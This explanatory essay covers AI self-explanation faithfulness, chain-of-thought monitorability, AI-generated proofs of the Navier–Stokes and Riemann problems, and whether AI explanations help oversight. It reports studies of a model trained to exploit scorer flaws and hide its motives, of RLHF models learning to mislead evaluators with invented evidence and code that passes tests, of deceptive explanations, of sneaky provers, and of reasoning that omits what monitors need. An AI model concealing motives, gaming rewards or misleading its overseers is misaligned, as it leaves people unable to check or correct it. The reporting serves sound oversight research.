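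The hint tests fall in between. Anyone who reads a prompt containing a professor's opinion can guess that the opinion influenced the answer. A model that acknowledges this influence may be making the same guess about itself, and its acknowledgement would be true even if it were a guess. A correct guess is good enough for a supervisor who only wants to know about the hint. But a guessing model will probably do worse when its real reasons are unusual, which is when the supervisor most needs an accurate account.

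A more demanding comparison would give the second model access to the first model's activations and train it on the same examples. If the second model then did just as well, the first model's advantage would come from access to that information, not from anything special about describing itself.

Training can also make self-explanations worse. Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of Claude that other Anthropic researchers had deliberately given the hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the automatic scoring of its answers. For example, the scorer supposedly gave higher scores to poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. Training had also penalised the model for mentioning these flaws, so it concealed its motives when asked. The researchers found a direction inside the network that represented the flaws. It was active in all 100 of the short dialogues they tried, but in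 only 1 of 100 when the same text lacked the dialogue format. When they suppressed this direction and related ones, the probability that the model would begin the extra verse fell from about 48 to 12 per cent.

Training shapes what a model reports about itself, but the reports become faithful only if the trainer rewards true ones. This is easy when the trainer has inserted a concept into the model, because the trainer knows what the concept is. For ordinary behaviour, the trainer usually doesn't know the true explanation, and may end up rewarding plausible but false ones, such as a model's claim that it added two numbers by carrying the 1 when it actually used another method.

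### Whether self-explanations explain anything

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the text a model writes to explain its answer is not an explanation of the model. The model writes this text just as it wrote the answer, by predicting one word after another, without examining how it produced the answer. A true account of that process would have to draw on the training data, the network's weights or its activations. If the model can't access these, Sarkar says, its text can't possibly reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are meant to describe.

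The example of 36 + 59 fits Sarkar's argument. But the argument assumes that a model has no access to its activations, and in general it has some. As it writes, its attention layers can retrieve the internal results it computed for earlier words, as well as the words themselves. The insertion experiments show that it sometimes uses these results to explain itself. It can do this even though it writes its report by predicting words, because the predictions can depend on anything the network has computed.

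Sarkar adds that it makes no difference if the user asks for the answer and the explanation together. This overlooks their order, because a model that writes its reasoning first can use it to produce the answer, as Claude did when it took the square root of 64. Sarkar was writing in 2024, when most leading models did not yet reason at length before answering.

His standard for an explanation is also very strict. He observes that people successfully explain their behaviour without mentioning neurons. Likewise, "I chose C because the professor recommended it" can be a true explanation of a model's answer without mentioning activations, and a hint test can support or refute it.

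But Sarkar is right that a text can have the form of an explanation without being one, and that users can't tell the difference. He proposes that a system asked to explain its output should say that it is a language model and "incapable of explaining [its] own behaviour", then offer arguments for and against the output instead. Today that disclaimer would be correct for the sum but not for the square root. The system would be more accurate if it said that nobody has checked whether its explanation is faithful.

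### The monitorability of GPT-6 Astra

Supervisors who read a model's chain of thought need enough evidence to tell what the model is doing, not a complete account of its workings. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how well a monitor can infer particular properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Monitorability is related to faithfulness but differs from it. Young cites work by Meek and colleagues in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors.

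OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads Astra's chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did. In hint tests, the monitor has to say whether a planted change influenced Astra's answer. In other tests, it has to identify the steps by which Astra solved a problem, or say whether Astra's work has some property, such as cheating on a coding task.

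The score depends on the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most chain-of-thought lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs and are more often empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length, and it largely closed in several tests, but it remained in two. In one of these, on health questions, planting a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. Turpin and colleagues had found the same thing in much weaker models three years earlier.

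A monitor that saw only actions and final answers, however, did better with Astra than with Sol. In the same test about a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement in faithfulness. Young's 12 models showed the opposite pattern, with their reasoning mentioning hints that their answers left out. But a monitor that could see everything still did worse with Astra than with Sol at most of the lengths tested.

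The monitor in these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, so when OpenAI tested Sol, the monitor was reading reasoning in its own style. This may have exaggerated the gap between the two models, though it wouldn't explain why Astra writes so little.

OpenAI says that Astra seems to have less need to put its reasoning into words, and also tends to do so less. If so, the decline isn't evidence that the model is trying to hide anything, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. But the decline may be harder to reverse than if Astra merely tended to write less, because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down leaves its supervisors nothing to read. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called monitoring a model's written reasoning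 valuable but "fragile". OpenAI says that if future models decline in the same way, it will probably soon be much less confident that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

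## AI proofs and discoveries in practice, 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI systems wrote out every step of several important mathematical proofs, but the proofs were so long and obscure that experts could confirm the theorems were true without being able to explain why.

### Two kinds of proof

If you add up the odd numbers in order, the total is always a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. One proof uses algebra: if the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². The claim is true for n = 1, so it is true for 2, 3 and every number after that. The proof is valid, but a reader can follow it and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares.

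Another proof starts with n rows of n dots. To enlarge this square to n + 1 rows of n + 1, one adds n dots along the side, n along the bottom and one in the corner. That makes 2n + 1, the next odd number. Someone who has seen this can answer new questions, such as what happens with cubes. Each new layer of a cube takes 3n² + 3n + 1 dots, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 should be a cube, and it is 64, or 4³. So what-if questions can help identify a proof that explains, even in mathematics.

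In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical notion of proof from an intelligible one. A machine can check a logical proof without understanding it. An intelligible proof conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, connect with what they know and use elsewhere. They argue that the two used to go together because no mathematician could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true.

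This was never entirely so. In 1976 mathematicians used computers to check thousands of cases in a proof that four colours are enough for any map. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London points out that some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands only their own part. But somebody understands each part of such a paper, which was not true of the largest AI proofs of 2026 when they came out.

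### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for software to check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the axioms or earlier results, and it does not assess whether the step is elegant or useful.

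The kernel checks the statement in the file, which may not be the statement its author had in mind. The Riemann Hypothesis, for example, concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), where s is a complex number (a number with two parts, which one can picture as a point on a map). When the first part, called the real part, is greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For other values of s this sum doesn't converge to a number, so mathematicians extend the function by other means. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that at every other zero, the real part of s is exactly one half. If someone carelessly wrote a statement covering only the values of s where the sum converges, Lean would accept a short proof, because the function is never zero there. The theorem would be true but useless, and only someone who read the statement would notice.

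The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows how much checking is needed beyond what Lean's kernel does. The volunteers used an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools compared that statement with the theorem the code proves, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

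The extra checkers are useful because Lean has had bugs, and checkers written by different people in different languages are unlikely to share a bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a false proof, a few lines long, that Lean accepted. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

In 2026 dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Kevin Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to do the same job with human volunteers, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Experts had understood Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s, so the Lean version added certainty to an explanation they already had, without making the theorem easier to understand.

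### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real water can't do this, so such a "blow-up" would mean the equations had stopped describing the flow. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

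Engineers didn't need a solution to the problem. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, wrote on 3 September 2026 that a solution would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate (Tao 2026). The problem was valuable because work on it was likely to produce further advances, and he warned that a mostly AI-generated solution might contaminate the problem as a source of those advances.

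Five days later OpenAI announced a solution. After hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Clay problems, it had put about 10,000 AI agents to work on Navier–Stokes. They ran for 88 hours and generated about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would cost roughly $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The result was a 166-page paper and a Lean version of the proof, which compiled. The blow-up needs an outside force on the fluid, such as stirring, which the Clay rules allow.

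Most mathematicians believed the proof but disliked the paper. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or show how an idea in one place contributes to another. He said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much," though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

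The agents may have had a good explanation for the construction that isn't in the paper. At a few hundred words a page, the paper is about a millionth of the text they generated. The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) says in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. But he also describes the solutions as messy, ad hoc and poorly motivated. If that is true of the reasoning as well as the writing, there may be no better explanation to recover. The agents' working notes would be better evidence on this than the paper.

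A month later, on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The paper resembles an unfaithful self-explanation in that a mathematician who spends weeks on its 166 pages is studying an argument that Lean hasn't certified, while the certified argument has no written account.

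### The October manuscripts

On the day of Hansen's report, OpenAI published hundreds more results from an unreleased model. Information Age (2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, and Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* counts over 350 findings. Much of the difference is probably because some reports count papers and others count problems.

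OpenAI soon retracted three of the papers because of an elementary error, and amended several others whose mistakes had invalidated their results. It said it had formalised about 300 of the main results in Lean. For the rest, readers had to rely on the papers, which were often unreadable. One mathematician found a solution to one of his favourite problems in the collection, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

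Some mathematicians don't accept AI-written Lean code as a substitute for a proof written for human readers. Karagila (2026) writes that he has not read the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI preprint on set theory and does not intend to. Refusing to believe a theorem is hard to defend once its proof has passed several independent checkers and someone trustworthy has read its statement. But a mathematician can reasonably decline to spend months studying the proof, since they may learn nothing from it except that the theorem is true.

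In late October, OpenAI said that a model had proved part of another Clay problem, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, in 1,147 pages. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Mathematicians who complained about the unreadable papers also objected to this secrecy.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are actually 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in such estimates never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 for a million. Hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis. In March, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as quoted in Understanding AI, that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were "pretty sure a new type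 of mathematics has to be created", or a new connection found between two areas, to solve it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes further independent checks, the latest on 26 November, all of which passed. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* still called the solution unconfirmed in late November, and the Hindustan Times wrote that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the code states the real problem.

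There was also confusion about the length. Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He admitted in the same post that the Lean code is "full of garbage". By early December the main claims stood like this:

| Claim | Machine check | Written account |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | The Lean code compiles, and experts generally accept the result | 166 pages, which don't match the code |
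| Navier–Stokes with no outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | Incomplete at release, because a file of numerical data was missing | 79 pages |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI, October) | None made public | 1,147 pages, withheld |
| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Several independent checkers accept the proof, and experts have vetted the statement | An incomplete guide of 265 pages, by Rubinstein |

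The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A Lean certificate alone doesn't satisfy its rules, which require publication, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Who found what

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from the announcement, which gives some idea of how the work was divided. Alpöge started from an argument by Stepanov, who had proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. That argument uses multiplicity, which is how many times over a function is zero at a point. For example, x³ is zero three times over at x = 0, which differentiating it shows, because 3x² and 6x are also zero there. The argument is hard to carry over to the original hypothesis because nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

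Alpöge steered the work towards a setting in which a sequence of operations called theta lifts might play the role of multiplicity. Claude then proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, which means 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge presents this as the line that would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

This suggestion is better evidence than the 17 million lines that Claude had something like an explanation. It gives a single rule for every X, and Alpöge says there was a reason for it, because each lift mimics one degree of multiplicity. But the account is his, and he conceded in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

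A what-if question could test this. The Davenport–Heilbronn function has much the same symmetry as the zeta function but also has zeros off the critical line, so any explanation of why the Riemann Hypothesis is true must use a property that the zeta function has and this one lacks. An examiner could ask Claude which step of its proof fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function, then check the answer in Lean. A good answer would show that Claude can do more with the proof than reproduce it.

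Alpöge chose both the problem and the approach, which also matters for some criteria. Neither the Riemann proof nor OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would meet Deutsch's criterion, for example, because people chose both problems. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" (New York Times, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*).

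An earlier result comes a little closer. In August Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, had failed but had found a new result about the zeta function in the process. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. But who chose the problem doesn't matter to someone who judges understanding by what-if questions.

### Whether to publish a proof nobody understands

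Brian Conrad of Stanford told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematicians, like other scientists, are really trying to find out why things are so, and he thought the proof did not help with that at all. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes him alongside Andrew Granville, who called the release "garbled" and said that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first.

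Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended the release. Using Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, he said that Alpöge had found the book containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional way. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a 2026 post on his blog Persiflage, Calegari calls an AI-assisted proof a new kind of intellectual achievement. He tells his students that understanding is the goal, and thinks that anyone who does mathematics in order to understand it has much to look forward to.

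The image of a library of every possible book understates the work, because such a library contains far more wrong proofs than right ones and finding the right one is most of the achievement. Alpöge could recognise it only because Lean could check it. But Calegari is right about the practical question. Within five days of the release, other people had verified the proof, started a guide to it and made it far shorter. They could not have done any of this if Alpöge had kept the proof back until he understood it.

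A better argument for Conrad's side concerns incentives. Cohn observes that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even if they end up understanding it better than the discoverer. If the credit for being first goes to AI systems, mathematicians may have less reason to do the slow work that produces understanding. Cohn expects these norms to change, perhaps quickly.

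### Whether AI systems can digest proofs

Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for turning a correct proof into something that mathematicians understand and can build on. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he writes that people who solve a problem themselves do much of this without being asked, by recording what was difficult, citing the work they relied on and learning from their failures. He warns that AI tools may achieve the stated goal without doing these other things. AI systems might also help fill this gap, and the Riemann proof is the best test so far of whether they can.

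As a first step, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two shorter versions of the Lean proof on 25 November. One has about 300,000 lines and aims to be readable. The other has about 76,000, less than one two-hundredth of the original. Both prove exactly the same theorems. The compression is impressive, and some philosophers regard compression as a large part of explanation. But the readable version is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof is not the easiest to follow. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) makes the fair point that even a shortened computer proof differs from reasoning written for mathematicians to study.

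People can also simplify a proof before they understand it. Some years ago the mathematician Peter Scholze had doubts about a difficult proof of his own, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to Lean (2026), the team used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. So Claude could have shortened the Riemann proof without understanding it.

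Rubinstein's guide comes closer to digesting the proof. He wrote it with Claude, Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and Gemini, in the style of classical number theory, and it grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two further estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses. It proves none of them outright, but works through the simplest case in full. A reader can therefore see how the steps depend on each other, but would still have to search the Lean code to find out which of the thirteen hypotheses contains the main idea.

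It is hard to say how much credit the AI systems deserve for this, because Rubinstein, an expert, decided what the guide should look like. The latest reports also differ on how well people understand the proof, though both can be true. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* said in early December that Fields medallists were starting to understand it, but named none. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported Maynard, a Fields medallist, as saying that no human yet fully understands it. No mathematician has yet learned enough from an AI-written account to say why the hypothesis holds.

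Cohn argues that nobody can understand ideas deeply by passively absorbing what someone else has written, however skilled the teacher. Readers have to question the ideas and reconstruct them. An AI system could make this much quicker by answering questions about any step, at any level of detail, which a printed paper can't do.

### Sciences without a proof checker

In medicine or materials science, no software can certify that an answer is right. A chemist who gets an unexplained answer from a model has to run an experiment, which may be slow, expensive or ambiguous. Mathematicians can accept a result and look for the explanation later, but in the empirical sciences the explanation is often part of the reason for believing the result.

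Physics depends on experiments too, as a Defector article points out, because they ultimately decide between theories that are equally possible on paper. The article calls the results of using AI in physics mixed, and mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This failure is only weak evidence against the models, since physicists haven't produced an accepted theory either.

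The best-known success in the empirical sciences is from February 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells. The same pieces turned up in many species, although a virus can usually infect only a few. The team had found out why but hadn't published it. The shells pick up tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria a shell can enter. The team asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents, how the same pieces could turn up in so many species. In two days it proposed several hypotheses and ranked the team's explanation first.

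The system's hypothesis gave a mechanism and not just a prediction, because it implies what would happen if a shell had a different tail. The team's experiments had already confirmed it, but the result was unpublished, so the system could not have read it. However, New Scientist later reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team, which described how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The system still had to infer that tails from several kinds of virus would explain the range of species. That was a real step, as large as many human discoveries, but much smaller than the first reports suggested.

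## Whether machine-made explanations help people oversee AI

A machine's explanation can make people better at judging its answers or just more willing to accept them. The two effects feel much the same to the person receiving the explanation, so experimenters have to look at what people do afterward.

### Learning chess from AlphaZero

The chess program AlphaZero plays far better than any person. Players usually learn from such programs by using them to analyse particular positions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract general ideas from the program and teach them to grandmasters.

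AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a line of play that the program prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the two. If z⁺ is the activation at some step of the preferred line and z⁻ the activation at the same step of a rejected line, they required

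v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, or the reverse for plans that avoid something. Many directions can meet these conditions, so they took the one whose components have the smallest total size, which sets most of the components to zero. The result represents something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of, though at this stage nobody knows what.

They then kept only the candidate concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained this version on some of the positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They also removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, because patterns from human games could describe those concepts just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could.

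Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

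Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small and that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to rule this out. The researchers ran that comparison only with the student networks, which improved much less from studying random positions than from studying positions chosen to illustrate a concept.

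The grandmasters also saw only AlphaZero's moves and calculations, with no verbal explanation or label for the concept, so people had to work out the explanation themselves. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put his bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked from g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The grandmaster called this clever and explained what White gains from the pawn's new position. The researchers found that with the pawn on h6, White can later sacrifice the queen and stand better, but that the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

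Learning from a machine also differs from overseeing one. AlphaZero's choice counted as the correct answer in every puzzle, and the grandmasters had good reason to trust it. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a grandmaster who considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because he thought Black had a good reply. In the study, this counted as a failure to learn, but the same objection would have been good oversight if AlphaZero had been wrong.

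### Accepting wrong answers

A study of oversight therefore has to include wrong answers and count them separately, because when a machine is usually right, persuasion alone can look like help. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Without explanations, a supervisor accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, so she judges 56 + 18 = 74 answers correctly. If the machine then adds explanations that make every answer more convincing, she might accept 90 per cent of the right answers and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, and judge 63 + 15 = 78 correctly. Her accuracy has gone up, but she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and she now accepts 15 wrong answers instead of 12.

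Training can make this worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward depends on people's approval. The study used two models with 7 billion parameters each, which was small for the time. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices, and the other wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

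For the reading task, the researchers tried two automatic substitutes for human approval. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about these passages, and the other imitated the general preferences of users who compare chatbots on a public website. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

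| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks, though people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

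On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently, while the untrained one sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't making less effort.

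When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, so the reward caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning itself. They also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, but it did little better than guessing, even though a similar method had earlier detected bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly. The models are now old and the evaluators had little time, so the error rates don't apply to current systems, but developers create the same incentive whenever they reward answers that people can't check properly.

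Unlike Wen and colleagues, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared answers with and without explanations, in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They had 589 people rate 20 statements each, either trivia or news headlines, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Participants could change their ratings after receiving feedback from an AI system. Some got only a label calling the statement true or false, and others also got an explanation. Everyone received both honest and deceptive feedback.

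Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than deceptive labels or honest explanations did. The comparison with honest explanations is less informative, because deception may have had more room to change beliefs. People who already rate a true headline 4 out of 5 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

Participants found an explanation less credible when it did not logically support its conclusion. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot bad logic. This would help against some deceptive explanations, but someone who checks only the logic will accept a valid argument that starts from a false premise.

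### Out-persuading experts

AI systems can change people's opinions as well as their beliefs about facts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The participants then discussed the proposal by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters among them chose the topics for everyone and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

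| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

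In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

In the experiment that matters most for oversight, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. People also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less.

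Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness very well (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). People could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were as closely associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as true ones were. A supervisor's feeling that she has learned something from an explanation is therefore a very poor test of whether it is accurate.

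The limit on the AI changed the length and speed of its replies and the number of claims it made, all together, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible for the result. Policy proposals also have no correct rating, so nobody can tell whether the people who changed their minds judged worse than before. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring about politics but less so about oversight, because a supervisor who approves a plan may not get to reconsider it months later.

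### Training for answers that a weaker checker can verify

If rewarding approval produces convincing answers, developers could instead reward answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three models against each other:

- a small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct;
- a "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted;
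- a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that fooled it.

The sneaky prover improves the verifier. Without it, the verifier would see few convincing mistakes and be easy to fool. During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, though nobody had trained the prover on human judgements.

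A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one also trained to make its solutions easy to check, but people found its solutions harder to check. The researchers called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. A developer who wants both accuracy and checkability could let one model find the answer and train another to present it clearly, but the presentation might then no longer match how the first model found the answer.

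People also became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. Users can't tell which prover wrote a solution, though the developer can, and training has made both provers' solutions more convincing. The method also needs problems with known answers, since otherwise there would be no way to score the provers' solutions. It could still help with harder problems if the clear writing carries over to them, but Kirchner and colleagues' results, which come from people working under time limits, don't show that it does.

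Lean's kernel is a more extreme example of a weak checker. Barring bugs, even a much more capable prover can't get it to accept a false step. But it also accepted the unreadable proofs of 2026, so a machine may be able to check an answer that no person can follow. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier was a language model reading ordinary text, which may be why its scores partly matched people's preferences.

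### Machines that explain other machines

A large network has far too many parts for people to describe one by one, so researchers have handed much of the work to language models. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages in which a neuron was active and writes a short description, such as "names of people".
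2. Given only this description and some new text, GPT-4 predicts how active the neuron will be at each word.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity, where 1 is a perfect match.

Just over 1,000 neurons got descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most descriptions scored far lower. A description can score well without anyone finding it convincing, which is an advantage over judging it by human approval. However, the score depends on the text used for the test.

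Suppose a neuron in fact responds to any capitalised word in the middle of a sentence, and GPT-4 describes it as responding to names of people. The test text has 20 words: five names, one city and 14 ordinary words. The neuron is active for six of them and the description predicts five, so the correlation is

(5 × 14 − 0 × 1)/√(5 × 15 × 6 × 14) = 70/79.4 = 0.88.

That is an excellent score for a wrong description. On a passage from a geography book with one name, five cities and 14 ordinary words, the same description would score only 14/√(1 × 19 × 6 × 14) = 0.35. An engineer who saw only the first score might switch the neuron off to stop the network from identifying people, which would also change how it handles cities, months and company names.

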